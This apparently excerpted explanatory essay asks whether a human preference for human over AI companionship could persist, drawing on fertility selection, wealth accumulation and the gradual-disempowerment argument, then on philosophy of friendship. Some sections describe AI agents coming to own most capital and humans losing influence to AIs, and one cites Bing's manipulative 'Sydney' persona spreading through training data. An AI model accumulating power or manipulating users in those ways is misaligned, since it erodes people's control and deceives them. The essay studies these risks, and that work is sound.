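Collins and Page applied the breeder's equation to family size. Large families contain more children than small ones, so the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. If women have 1.8 children on average and family sizes vary as a standard formula for random counts predicts, the average child comes from a family of 2.8. The selection differential, which is the difference between these averages, is therefore one child. With a heritability of 0.3, family size should rise by 0.3 children per generation if nothing else changes.

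This raised the standard forecasts for 2100 from 1.85 to 2.67 children per woman in North America, and from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion people worldwide.

The American birth rate has so far fallen rather than risen, from about 1.84 children per woman in 2015 to about 1.6 in 2024. Nine years is too short to refute a theory about generations, but the fall shows how easily other changes can outweigh a rise of 0.3 children every 30 years. Collins and Page's forecast assumes that no new way of life will reduce births. They acknowledged that some developments could make the forecast wrong, including AI and virtual reality attractive enough to change how much people see of one another.

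The resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes is also weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes early figures from the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Several later studies found the link stable or growing, but *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France it was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s, after adjustment for social and economic differences.

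Even a strong resemblance between parents and children wouldn't guarantee that the preference of larger families spreads. In the two-group example with 60% retention, parents who prefer humans have more children than others do, and their children are more likely than other children to share the preference. The preference still dies out, even though a researcher would find a clear correlation between parents and children in every generation.

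The model in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) fits AI companions better than the breeder's equation does, because it allows for new ways of life. Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that people in the model inherit a preference for one kind of life but can adopt it only if they see somebody living it. At the start, 80% would prefer a life with few children, yet they have large families because they know of no alternative. Once a few people set an example, small families spread quickly. Those who want many children even after seeing the alternative then become more common in each generation, and birth rates recover.

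The share of people who would be willing to live with a machine could be just as large. Nearly everyone has lived with other people, but that is little evidence of how many would have chosen a machine, because until recently nobody could. The model predicts that the preference for humans will fall steeply when AI companions become familiar, then recover slowly among the descendants of people who still don't want one.

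In a second version of the model, new ways of life keep appearing and children's preferences can differ from their parents'. Birth rates recover only partly, according to the Royal Society's *A fertile future?*, and Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility may persist if such innovations continue. Both versions leave out governments, mass media and limits on resources, so they can show that these outcomes are possible but not which is more likely.

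People without children can also spread their way of life. A childless streamer with an AI partner and two million teenage followers could influence far more children than a parent typically does. Colleran describes a model in which a preference for small families spreads even though natural selection strongly favours large ones, as long as people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm.

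### The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox

Communities that limit outside influence can avoid much of this. Colleran gives the Old Order Anabaptists, who include many of the Amish, as an example of a culturally isolated group that keeps having large families within a society that doesn't.

The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that North America had about 178,000 Amish people in 2000 and 400,000 in 2024. Outsiders rarely join, so the population grows because families are large and roughly 85% or more of children stay Amish. If that growth rate continued and the rest of the American population stayed the same size, the Amish would make up half the country in about two centuries. They would probably run short of farmland before then and have to live differently.

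Ultra-Orthodox Jews make up about one in seven Israelis, and their number grows by about 4% a year, fast enough to double in 18 years. Women in the community have more than six children on average. A group with six children per woman nearly triples in size each generation, so it could still grow by about 40% each generation if half of its children left the group.

Retention can change a lot over time. In Pew Research Center's 2013 survey of American Jews, 83% of adults under 30 who grew up Orthodox, not only ultra-Orthodox, were still Orthodox, compared with 22% of those 65 and over. The young may have had less time to leave, but many of the older people probably left decades ago, when Orthodox communities were weaker. A forecast based on the older generation would have missed the later growth, and one based on today's young adults could overestimate future growth.

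Birth rates in these communities can also fall. The ultra-Orthodox rate in Israel was about seven and a half children per woman in the early 2000s. American women born in the 1970s had, on average, about a fifth fewer children than those born in the 1940s, whether or not they attended religious services. In surveys of 48 mostly developing countries, the number of children women have had by age 30 has been falling in all but two.

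In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) are more confident that such groups will prevail. They simulated populations in which parents can put effort into passing on their identity, and found that groups with high fertility and high retention make up a growing share of the population until the total population grows. In their world simulation, Muslims become the largest religious tradition within ten generations.

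The model projects that the total population will grow when Americans are grouped by religion, but shrink when the same Americans are grouped by race. The religious version uses the number of children older women have had, while the racial version uses birth rates from 2023, after a long decline. The finding that high-fertility groups gain share is more believable than the finding that they reverse the fall in population.

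The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox had large families long before AI companions existed, for reasons that include religious duty, early marriage and help from neighbours with childcare. Their growth is therefore weak evidence for Imas's claim that wanting human company leads people to have children.

Technology may still play some part. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, Daniel Hess, a researcher who campaigns for higher birth rates, cites work by Stone and colleagues showing that the Amish groups with the highest fertility avoid phones completely. But groups that ban phones also tend to be strict about schooling, dress and work, so the phone bans may have little effect on fertility.

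The preference for humans could nevertheless spread along with the religion. If communities that reject AI companions grow from 1% of the population to half of it, the preference becomes more common too, whatever their reasons for having children. Biologists call a similar process in genetics hitchhiking. The preference would spread this way only as long as the communities kept rejecting AI companions. A religious authority could approve an AI companion for lonely widowers, then for shy young men, and the community could keep having six children per family while its members confided in AI companions.

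This seems a more plausible way for births to restore the preference than genetic evolution, because the differences in fertility are large. The result would also differ from what Imas described. Most people would again prefer human company because small, strict communities had grown large, rather than because the rest of society had regained the preference.

### Children without a romantic partner

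Patel replied to Imas that the outcome depends on how people reproduce. Imas accepted the point and limited the argument to a world where reproduction still happens roughly as it does now.

Some friends already have a child together without any romance between them, either sharing a home or taking turns caring for the child. Two such friends could each have an AI partner and still be devoted parents. They might argue less than many married couples, since neither would depend on the other for affection. Separating romantic love from parenthood would also be less new than it sounds, since marrying for love is itself fairly recent.

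Even moderate use of such arrangements could undo the selection effect. Suppose they let the indifferent make up half of their shortfall in births, raising their growth factor from 0.6 to 0.8. With 80% retention, the preference for humans would then die out instead of holding steady at half of the population.

Medicine may further weaken the link between wanting a human partner and having children. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, describes how clinics use AI during in vitro fertilisation to adjust hormone treatment, assess eggs and sperm, and choose which embryos to transfer. If this raises success rates, a 38-year-old woman could have a child more easily, whether she has never wanted a husband or has spent ten years looking for one. Better treatment would weaken selection for the preference only if it helped people who are indifferent to human partners more than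 it helped people who find a partner late.

Cost could limit the effect. Adserà notes that fertility treatment is expensive, that public funding varies between countries and that educated, wealthier people use it more. An artificial womb that could carry a whole pregnancy would be a bigger change, because it would remove one of the main physical burdens of having a child alone, though someone would still have to care for the baby.

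People who live for centuries would also weaken the argument, as Trammell pointed out, since those who have few children would still be around.

### What AI may do to births

Hess thinks AI is more likely to lower birth rates than to raise them. It could cut the earnings of young graduates, and of young men in particular, which would make it harder for them to marry. AI companions could also draw some people away from dating, and Hess expects them to reduce births even if users see the apps as mere entertainment. These are informed guesses based on earlier technologies, and researchers still dispute how those technologies affected births.

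Adserà is less sure whether births overall will rise or fall. AI could replace some of the jobs that women hold and make others more productive, and it could give parents flexible hours or keep them on call all evening. Adserà is more confident that gaps between educated and less educated people will widen.

Imas's argument depends less on the total number of births than on who has the children. If AI cut everyone's births by a fifth, the population would shrink faster, but the shares in the two-group example would stay the same. Selection requires a difference in birth rates between people who prefer humans and people who don't. Some uses of AI could widen that difference, and others could reverse it.

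AI matchmaking would probably widen the difference in birth rates, because only people who want a human partner would use it. Adserà cites research by Gina Potarca, which found that highly educated women in Germany married at lower rates than other women when they met partners offline, but at higher rates when they met them online. They seemed better able to find men online who shared their views on marriage. An AI that knew its users well might extend that advantage to more people. But so far, dating apps may have reduced marriages in the United States, and the companies that make them can lose a customer whenever a match succeeds.

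Automated childcare could have the opposite effect. In a survey by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 65 AI researchers in Britain and Japan estimated that machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic work within a decade. The estimate was 44% for housework and 28% for looking after others. Less laundry would help most parents about equally, but a robot that could comfort a crying baby at night would help only those willing to use it. These parents might have a third child, while those who insisted on comforting the baby themselves stopped at two. Births would then favour people who are comfortable with machines in the family.

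Hess doubts that this will happen soon, because robots still can't replace a human babysitter. People who accept a robot nanny also may not accept an AI confidant. A mother could let a machine change nappies so that she has the energy to see her friends, and her children might learn from her that machines are for chores.

### Whether selection can keep up

Biologists disagree even about which way AI would push human evolution. *Smaller brains?* (Brooks, 2024) compares AI's effect to the domestication of dogs. Wolves began to live near people around 30,000 years ago. People chased off or killed the more aggressive ones, so the wolves that stayed gradually became tamer. Nobody planned this, and AI might also change people by accident.

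Brooks thinks machines that imitate friendship could make people more wary of anyone they meet through a screen, or that later generations could feel less lonely without human company and become more solitary. Natural selection might favour solitary people if those who cope well alone stayed healthier, found work more easily and still had children, perhaps with a donor or a friend. Brooks stresses that all of this is speculative and quite likely wrong. According to Neuroscience News, the paper behind the essay suggests that AI's cultural effects may outweigh its genetic ones in the near term.

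AI changes too fast for selection to adapt people to any one version of it. Under the generous assumptions above, genetic selection would need 250 years to raise the preference by half a standard deviation, and a generation takes about 30. The children of people who refused to confide in ChatGPT, released in November 2022, will be choosing partners in the 2050s, when the alternative may be a robot with a warm body and a lifetime's memory of its owner. Each new machine could attract some people whose parents found the previous one easy to resist, much as new ways of life keep birth rates low in the second version of Kolk and colleagues' model.

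Collins and Page give a reason to think that selection could still restore the preference. As people adapt to modern life, a new development will reduce births among the growing part of the population only if it differs in kind from what that group has already withstood. People's reasons for refusing AI companions therefore matter. Someone who dislikes a chatbot because it forgets things or flatters too much has no protection against a better one, and neither do children who inherit the same tastes. A moral objection to intimacy with any machine, which is closer to what Imas described, could protect people against every version.

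Surveys could start now to separate people who refuse AI companions because of the technology's current faults from people who would refuse them anyway. Researchers could ask people who say they would never use a companion whether they would still refuse one with none of those faults. They could then ask those people's children the same question.

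## Whose preferences would direct the long-run future

Even if birth rates eventually made the preference for human company nearly universal, the people who held it might have little influence. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which 999 want a dance hall and one wants a bigger data centre. The dance hall would easily win a referendum. But if the one person owns nine tenths of the town's wealth, most of its builders, land and electricity will go to the data centre, though the others can still dance if they can afford to rent a room.

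People without much wealth have influence today partly because they vote, employers need their work, and governments need their taxes. AI could weaken each of these sources of influence.

### Why the biggest savers gain influence

For most of history, accumulating capital was partly self-defeating. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain this with hammers. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated tools, each extra tool earned them less and workers' wages rose. If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, this no longer happens. Nearly all income then comes from owning capital, and whoever reinvests the largest share of their income keeps getting richer relative to everyone else.

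Trammell's argument doesn't imply that people who are happy with machines will end up owning most of the world's wealth. On Patel's podcast, Trammell compared two equally rich people, one of whom wants a human therapist while the other is fine with an AI. If both tire equally quickly of what extra capital can buy, they have about the same reason to save, and neither's wealth outgrows the other's. The one with the AI therapist may have some money left over each month, but will probably spend it on something else.

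People save more if they do not satiate, meaning they never reach the point where having more adds almost nothing. Trammell's example is someone who wants to explore the universe or enlarge their own mind without limit. That person might love their friends and hire human musicians, yet still put nearly all their money into spacecraft. Someone who has an AI husband and wants only a quiet flat would save very little.

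Trammell's essay for Forethought gives a formal version by adding an unlimited aim to the earlier formula for satisfaction from machine-made goods and human service. Suppose the consumer also wants to create happy artificial minds, each of which costs one unit of capital and is worth α points, however many already exist. If K is the consumer's capital, p the share of it that goes to creating minds, and L the amount of human service, satisfaction is:

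u = αpK + 10(1 − e^(−(1−p)K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

With α at 0.1, the consumer uses about 4.6 units of capital for personal enjoyment. After that, another unit of enjoyment is worth less than another mind, so the consumer spends the rest on creating minds. If there are 1,000 units of capital per person and one unit of human service, human service takes about 0.4% of spending. If the consumer liked human service just as much but had no wish to create minds, human service would take practically all spending.

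Trammell lists other things that some people may never get enough of, such as years of life. People may also save to win contests over politics or religion, where each side must spend more whenever its rivals do. A church trying to persuade everyone to value human company could therefore be among the most determined savers. Wealth tends to accumulate with people whose aims have no limit, and some of those aims may involve other people.

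### How long it would take

Suppose that one group holds 99% of all wealth and another holds 1%, and that everyone earns 6% a year. The large group spends half of its return, so its wealth grows by 3% a year. The small group reinvests everything and grows by 6%. The number of years until they are level is:

t = ln(99) / ln(1.06 / 1.03) ≈ 160

If everyone earned a 30% annual return and the large group spent two thirds of it, the large group's wealth would grow by 10% a year and the small group's by 30%. The two groups would have equal wealth after about 28 years.

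Fortunes don't usually grow undisturbed for that long, because heirs squander them and governments seize them. The last column of the table shows the results if the savers lose half their fortune every 30 years, with the losses spread evenly over time.

| Growth of the large group and the savers | Years until level, no losses | Years until level, with losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 6% | 160 | 820 |
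| 10% and 30% | 28 | 32 |

Losing half their wealth every 24 years would stop the savers from ever catching up at the lower growth rates, but would hardly slow them down at the higher ones. This may partly explain why the great fortunes of the past haven't taken over the economy. It also means the past may be a poor guide if AI makes capital grow much faster.

Savers also need the right attitude to risk. An investment that is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 40% each year gains 10% on average. But someone who invests all their money in it typically loses about 2% a year, because a good year followed by a bad one leaves 96% of the original sum. Someone who invests about 42% of their money each year and keeps the rest in cash typically gains 2%. This fraction comes from the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth. Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to people who start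 rich, save patiently, invest roughly by this rule and can bind their heirs to do the same.

### Whether anyone wants wealth without limit

Imas accepted that someone who wanted accumulation for its own sake would behave as Trammell described, but thought people's preferences don't usually work that way. People eventually have enough pleasures and then want admiration, which a tycoon may get more of by building libraries than by building another data centre. Tycoons also die, and if people get tired of what capital can buy, the return on it should fall, giving the rich less reason to invest and more reason to spend.

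Patel suggested that tycoons gave their money away largely because they were dying and didn't trust their children with it. Longer lives would remove the first reason, and a trust that kept investing by fixed rules could remove the second. Trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly already exist, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to make such commitments easier to enforce.

Past heirs also struggled to choose investments. A small fraction of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value that companies create now, and families who didn't invest in those firms fell behind. Patel thinks the Rockefellers might be trillionaires today if they could have bought an index fund, which holds a small share of every listed company. Investing across the whole economy may be getting harder again, since private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But this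 mostly shuts out small investors, so it would help the largest fortunes.

Imas had no reply to the suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough. The arithmetic supports that suggestion. If the savers in the example started with 0.01% of all wealth instead of 1%, they would take only twice as long to catch up, or about 320 years at the lower growth rates and 55 at the higher ones.

Imas is probably right about most people, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It depends more on whether returns stay high and property stays safe. A trust that needs 160 years needs courts that will enforce its terms throughout, despite any wars and changes of government, while one that needs 28 years could succeed within its founder's lifetime. The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), notes that the scenario involves many separate questions, including how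 easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

### Firms and AI agents that grow

The savers could also be firms or AI agents. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend the money on human instructors and performers, but he mostly leaves the profits in the company to build data centres. Firms that reinvest become a larger part of the economy, whether or not anyone planned it. Patel expects the same of firms run partly by AI, and doubts that the firms or agents that accumulate the most will be those that prefer human service.

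Suppose one chain of care homes pays people to sit with its residents, while another uses AI companions and spends the savings on opening more homes. After twenty years the second chain may have most of the beds, even if its managers are as fond of human company as the first chain's. But if families will pay enough extra for human carers, the first chain could grow faster. As long as firms sell to people, people's preferences affect which firms survive. Those preferences have less effect on firms that mainly sell to other automated firms, such as a robot factory that buys chips and sells robots to chip factories.

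AI agents that owned property and made their own decisions would be further removed from human tastes. Imas saw no reason to expect them to prefer dealing with humans. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how humans might lose influence to AI, argued that AIs will probably end up owning most capital, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AIs would understand them better than human investors. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, makes a similar point about the English aristocracy in Wiblin's highlights of their interview. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. If that happened again, even today's richest and most patient savers might not end up with very much.

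People could also hand over control voluntarily. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that competition rewards those who let AIs run more of their affairs, often giving them a goal as simple as making the most money. Owners might still be able to overrule their AIs, but they could fall behind rivals if they did.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence even if no AI rebels. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because, until now, none of them could run without human work. Governments that needed skilled workers built schools, and those that needed willing soldiers and taxpayers extended rights. Governments funded by oil have had less need to listen to their citizens, and the same could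 be true of a government funded by taxes on AI.

The argument about culture bears most directly on human company. Kulveit and colleagues treat customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every custom has needed people to carry it on, so one that badly harmed its community tended to disappear along with it. AIs can increasingly write songs and stories, choose who hears or reads them, and discuss them with one another. A custom could then spread because AIs pass it on easily, even if it is bad for people.

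An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because models reproduced it so easily.

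Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to spread because affection and patience are scarce among people and AIs can supply both without limit. Societies took decades to learn to be wary of spam and addictive games, and they have had little time to learn similar caution about AI partners. Some people in relationships with AIs have a personal interest in changing the culture and are already trying to reduce the stigma.

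Human culture might still flourish, with people holding more dances and writing more love songs than ever, even as they decide less and less about anything else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possible future to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities have little power in the states around them.

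*Gradual Disempowerment* mostly offers reasoning and historical comparisons, and nobody has measured how much of a culture's usefulness to people comes from its need for human hosts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help, such as the share of popular films and books that people make, and how common and deep relationships with AIs become.

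### Competing with AIs for regard

Duvenaud expects people to compete with AIs for sympathy as well as for jobs. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Duvenaud gave the example of OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o. So many users had grown attached to the model and protested that the company kept it running. Duvenaud agreed with the host, Rob Wiblin, that this wasn't disempowerment in itself, since people got what they asked for. But it shows how people's affection for an AI can direct resources to it, in this case computing power.

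Duvenaud thinks many people will go further and campaign for AI rights. Some will do it for the sake of their companions, and others to be on the winning side, especially if they have little to lose under the current system. People who defend human interests could come to seem backward. In Duvenaud's example, a family lives contentedly on an acre of land and takes no part in the economy. Other people and AIs start to see this as selfish, because the same land and energy could support millions of artificial beings who seem kinder and more deserving.

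A weaker preference for humans could itself shift power to machines. People who love an AI may vote to let it own property, after which it would no longer depend on people loving it.

In his response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that as long as people have most of the money, they will decide what kind of culture sells, even if AIs produce it. Duvenaud accepts that there will be a market for things people enjoy as long as people have something to spend. The worry is that this market will become tiny compared with trade between machines, and will survive only if the machines leave it alone. Davidson's point seems right for as long as people keep their wealth, so the cultural danger depends heavily on the economic one.

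Duvenaud estimates a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100. Much of that estimate depends on his judgement about what is valuable. It would fall to 5% or 10% if he counted a world of thriving, competing AIs without humans as a good outcome.

### Cultures that drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human culture was going wrong before AI arrived. In his Overcoming Bias essay *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay healthy when there are many of them, they change slowly, and the ones that go wrong die out. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly destroyed the ones that coped badly. Now elites everywhere share much the same culture, activists change it quickly, and peace and wealth keep almost any culture alive.

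If 100 separate villages each have a 10% chance per century of losing some useful custom, about ten will lose it in a century, and neighbouring villages that kept it may eventually replace them. If the villages merge into a single culture with the same 10% chance, either everyone keeps the custom or everyone loses it, and if it is lost, no neighbours are left to bring it back. The custom of relying on friends in hard times could disappear this way without anyone deciding to give it up.

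Hanson sees differences in birth rates as the main remaining selection pressure, and expects strict religious groups such as the Amish to dominate within a few centuries if present trends continue. But Hanson also expects their descendants to become rich and peaceful, and their culture to start drifting again. In that case, even if these groups' higher birth rates restored a preference for human company, that preference might not last.

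Hanson probably overstates how uniform the world is, at least on this subject. Gallup found that young people's views of AI companions differ widely between countries. The rules on these companions differ widely too. Selection by war and famine also favored conquest and obedience, so the cultures that survived weren't necessarily kind to their people.

### What could keep widely held values in charge

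Voting is the most direct check, because a majority that prefers human company can outvote a rich minority that doesn't care about it. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But citizens who don't work can't strike, and a government with an automated army wouldn't depend on soldiers who might refuse orders. Duvenaud also fears that people who live on a state income will spend their time fighting over its size, which would tempt governments to restrict protest.

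Wiblin doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force democratic governments to do this. Norway's history offers some support. It was already a strong democracy when it became rich from oil, and it went on sharing the money, whereas in Saudi Arabia the ruling family kept control. A country that already has working elections when AI arrives may be able to keep them, though Norway's government still needed its citizens' work.

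Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some power because they could cause damage, even if nobody needs their labour. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Such a state might also respond by trying to reduce the number of people.

Taxes could stop the savers from pulling ahead. In the worked example, if the savers' wealth grows 6% a year and everyone else's grows 3%, an annual tax of about 2.8% on the savers' wealth would cancel their advantage. If the rates are 30% and 10%, the tax would have to be about 15%. A flat tax on everyone wouldn't work, because the savers' wealth would still grow faster than everyone else's.

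Capital is hard to tax because it can move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new returns into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% annual return, or in less than a year at 100%. Robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce, and some might operate at sea or in space, beyond any country's reach.

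Governments could combine taxes with property rules. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year, and a government could require the same of individuals and trusts. But if savers earning 30% a year had to spend 5% of their wealth annually, their wealth would still grow by about 25% a year, and they would catch up after 36 years instead of 28. The minimum would have to rise with returns. Governments could also cap inheritances, limit how long a trust can last, or, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, restrict what AIs may own.

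How governments share the proceeds matters too. Imas worries that people who live on a monthly cheque depend on whoever is in office, and sees an advantage in giving everyone shares of their own. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that redistribution in general protects people from the economy by making them more dependent on the state. Shares avoid some of that dependence, but many people would sell theirs to the savers. Trammell and Patel therefore raise the possibility of limiting how fast people may spend their assets.

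If governments managed to cap inequality permanently, the size of each group would matter more than its savings, and birth rates would again help determine whose values prevail. Trammell and Patel note that families with many children would then do even better than they do now, because a larger family would no longer mean less education and lower earnings for each child.

None of these rules works well if only some countries adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that protect human influence may fall behind those that don't, and they see limits on AI mostly as a way to gain time. Duvenaud has come to think that a good outcome probably requires strong global agreement, though a bad agreement could lock in bad values just as firmly. AI might help by checking that everyone keeps their promises and by giving ordinary people advisers that serve their interests. But these tools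 may arrive after people have lost the influence they would need to shape the agreement.

### Where the preference could end up

If voters keep control, or if the richest savers happen to share their values, the preference for human company could persist and direct the long-run future. People who hold it wouldn't need to own most of the wealth, as long as their laws bound those who did. They could limit companion products, pay for human carers and set aside land for towns built around meeting other people. They would still have to decide how far to impose these policies on the minority who would rather live with machines.

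The preference for human company could also survive only in private life. Suppose the largest owners enjoy dinner with friends as much as anyone does, but put 99.9% of their income into computers and spacecraft. Almost everything the economy produces would have nothing to do with human company, yet few people might notice a difference in their friendships. Friends need time and somewhere to meet, which would cost very little in such a rich world. This arrangement could last a long time, particularly if owners who value their own friends see why others should be able to keep theirs. It would be less secure if land or energy became scarce and people had lost the political power to defend their share.

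The preference for other people would be in more danger if it faded among the people or AIs in power. They would have no personal reason to protect a way of life they didn't want, and might regard a rule that favours humans as prejudice. They would also own the companies that make AI companions and much of what children watch and read. Even if nearly everyone else still preferred people at first, the next generation might not, because they would learn about friendship partly from products whose owners saw nothing special in friendship between humans. How far this went would depend on how much parents, schools and any remaining elected governments could still influence what those products teach.

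## Whether losing the preference would be a loss

If people in 2150 no longer care whether their friends are human, that may or may not be a loss. It could be like the end of families singing around a piano in the evening, which most people today don't miss. Or they could be like someone who loses their sense of smell after an illness and stops looking forward to dinner, who has lost something even if they get used to it.

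Studies of wellbeing have given mixed results so far, and they can't fully settle whether losing the preference for other people would be a loss. Even if people with AI partners turned out to be as happy as everyone else, they could be missing something that isn't reflected in their happiness.

### Caring about someone for their own sake

In *This Endless Space between the Words*, the philosopher Troy Jollimore imagines a lover who feels nothing, but pretends so well that her partner never finds out. The relationship feels the same to the partner as a real one. Many people would still pity the partner, which suggests that they want to be loved as well as to feel loved.

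Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, turns this thought into a minimum condition for friendships, including some romances. Each person must care about the other for the other's sake, and that care must incline them to look after the other for the same reason. A chatbot can comfort its user, but Helton argues that it doesn't care about them, because it has no feelings or consciousness.

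The user also fails the condition, though less obviously. A user can be devoted to a chatbot, but on Helton's view nobody can do anything for its sake, because it has no interests of its own. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) illustrate the point by contrasting a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car only because people want cars to run, but cyanide is bad for a camel whatever people want from camels.

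Lott and Hasselberger also imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. A virus that made it repeat one word forever would be bad for the program. But the program works properly only when the character is miserable, so a user who wanted to be its friend would have to decide whether to help the program or the character.

One commenter asked Helton how anyone can be confident that chatbots have no desires, since a being with desires would seem to have interests. Helton told another commenter that we can explain chatbots more simply without assuming they have desires. Helton added that the human visual system also learns and makes predictions, and we don't think it wants anything. That is a reasonable view of current chatbots, but someone would have to make the case again for each new kind of AI.

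A friend or partner may also need to have a choice about staying. In an article from Rackham Graduate School, the philosopher Sven Nyholm says people value a commitment partly because the other person could one day leave. A companion that can't leave hasn't chosen its user over anyone else. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, however, Nyholm and Lily Frank don't rule out mutual love with an advanced robot.

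An AI that could love would raise a different problem. In *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, Klingsheim (2025) describes Anya, who buys an AI called Em for company. Em grows to care for Anya, but Anya decides to sell Em because she wants a new car. If Em can really care, the sale looks like slave trading, and Klingsheim doubts that a slave and an owner can be good friends. To be a good friend, an AI would therefore need the ability to care and the freedom to leave, and companies have little reason to sell a product that might leave.

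So far, these arguments show at most that today's AIs aren't friends, and someone who no longer wants friends might reply that this doesn't matter. Helton argues in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026) that the capacity for friendship, like the capacity for knowledge, is valuable even in people who don't value it. A person can't exercise that capacity by trying to befriend a chatbot, just as they can't learn about the world by earnestly practising pseudoscience. Helton thinks this failure is bad in itself, although relief from loneliness could outweigh it for an isolated person.

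A commenter objected that people who tie their own legs together for a joke do themselves no wrong, even though they can't walk. Someone who talks to a chatbot to feel less lonely, knowing it isn't a friend, seems to be in a similar position. The objection is convincing if this lasts an evening or a month, but less convincing if the person gives up human friendship for good.

### The experience machine

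Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known attempt to show that how a life feels is not all that matters. In the 1989 version, the machine can give people any experience they like, including loving someone and being loved in return. They enter for life and forget having done so. Everyone else can enter too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the argument in three steps:

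1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for them. (Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.)
3. So hedonism is false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another didn't want to plug into the machine. But Nozick thought contact with reality matters whether or not anyone wants it, and he asked what readers would choose only to help them see this. If he was right, people who had lost all desire for human company could still be missing something good.

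The answers may not be reliable evidence of that. About a third of those who refused in the first study seemed to ignore the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. When philosophers change the story so that people learn they are already in a machine, many don't want to leave. This suggests that some who refuse prefer whatever life they have now. Bramble replies that readers can forget their own choice and ask whether plugging in would be best for a stranger, and most still think it wouldn't.

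The philosopher Roger Crisp doubts that our dislike of the machine shows that contact with reality has value in itself. We might dislike it only because early humans who valued honest relationships were harder to deceive and so left more descendants. The same doubt applies to Imas's argument about births. If natural selection made everyone prefer human company, that would show that the preference helps people leave descendants, not that it is good for them. Bramble challenges Crisp to say which of our beliefs about a good life we could still trust by this reasoning, since evolution probably influenced most of them.

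Even if Nozick's argument works, it shows only that two lives can feel the same and not be equally good. It doesn't show how much contact with reality is worth, that someone in constant pain should refuse the machine, or that what life in the machine lacks is other people. If two friends entered the same machine and climbed an imaginary mountain together, their friendship would still be real.

An AI companion also differs from Nozick's experience machine in that its users generally know what it is and still have jobs and neighbours. His argument applies best to a user who has given up everyone else and believes that the companion loves them, and much less well to someone who chats to an AI on the bus.

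### In defence of robot friends

The philosopher John Danaher thinks robots could be friends even in a demanding sense that goes back to Aristotle. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher lists four common conditions for such a friendship: friends share values and interests, present themselves honestly, treat each other as equals and meet in varied circumstances. But nobody can look into a friend's mind to check, so people judge by how their friends behave. Danaher argues that if a robot behaved just as well, people would have no good reason to hold it to a stricter standard.

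Klingsheim replies that behaviour is evidence of friendship and not the friendship itself. In one example, Ala acts like a perfect friend to Pia but only wants to share her high social status. If Pia found out, she would conclude that Ala had never been much of a friend, although his behaviour hadn't changed. Klingsheim adds that kind behaviour is better evidence when it comes from a person, because we know that people can care and that people who don't care usually give themselves away. We know neither of these things about chatbots. This argument seems right, though it would be weaker if researchers found good evidence that an AI had feelings.

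Danaher also argues, without relying on what robots feel, that most friendships fall short of Aristotle's ideal and are still worth having. A tennis partner who lies about his job, for example, is still fun to play with. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, agrees that a relationship can be useful or enjoyable without being ideal, but denies that current chatbots can be ideal friends. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), Danaher's fuller treatment, adds that robots could improve friendships between humans.

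Danaher's example is the care of old people. Relatives often stay away because they find the physical side of care unpleasant, and ageing populations will have fewer young people to share the work. He suggests that a robot could also make an old person and their relative more equal. If a machine helps a father wash and dress, his son can come over to watch the football with him, and neither has to think of the visit as a duty.

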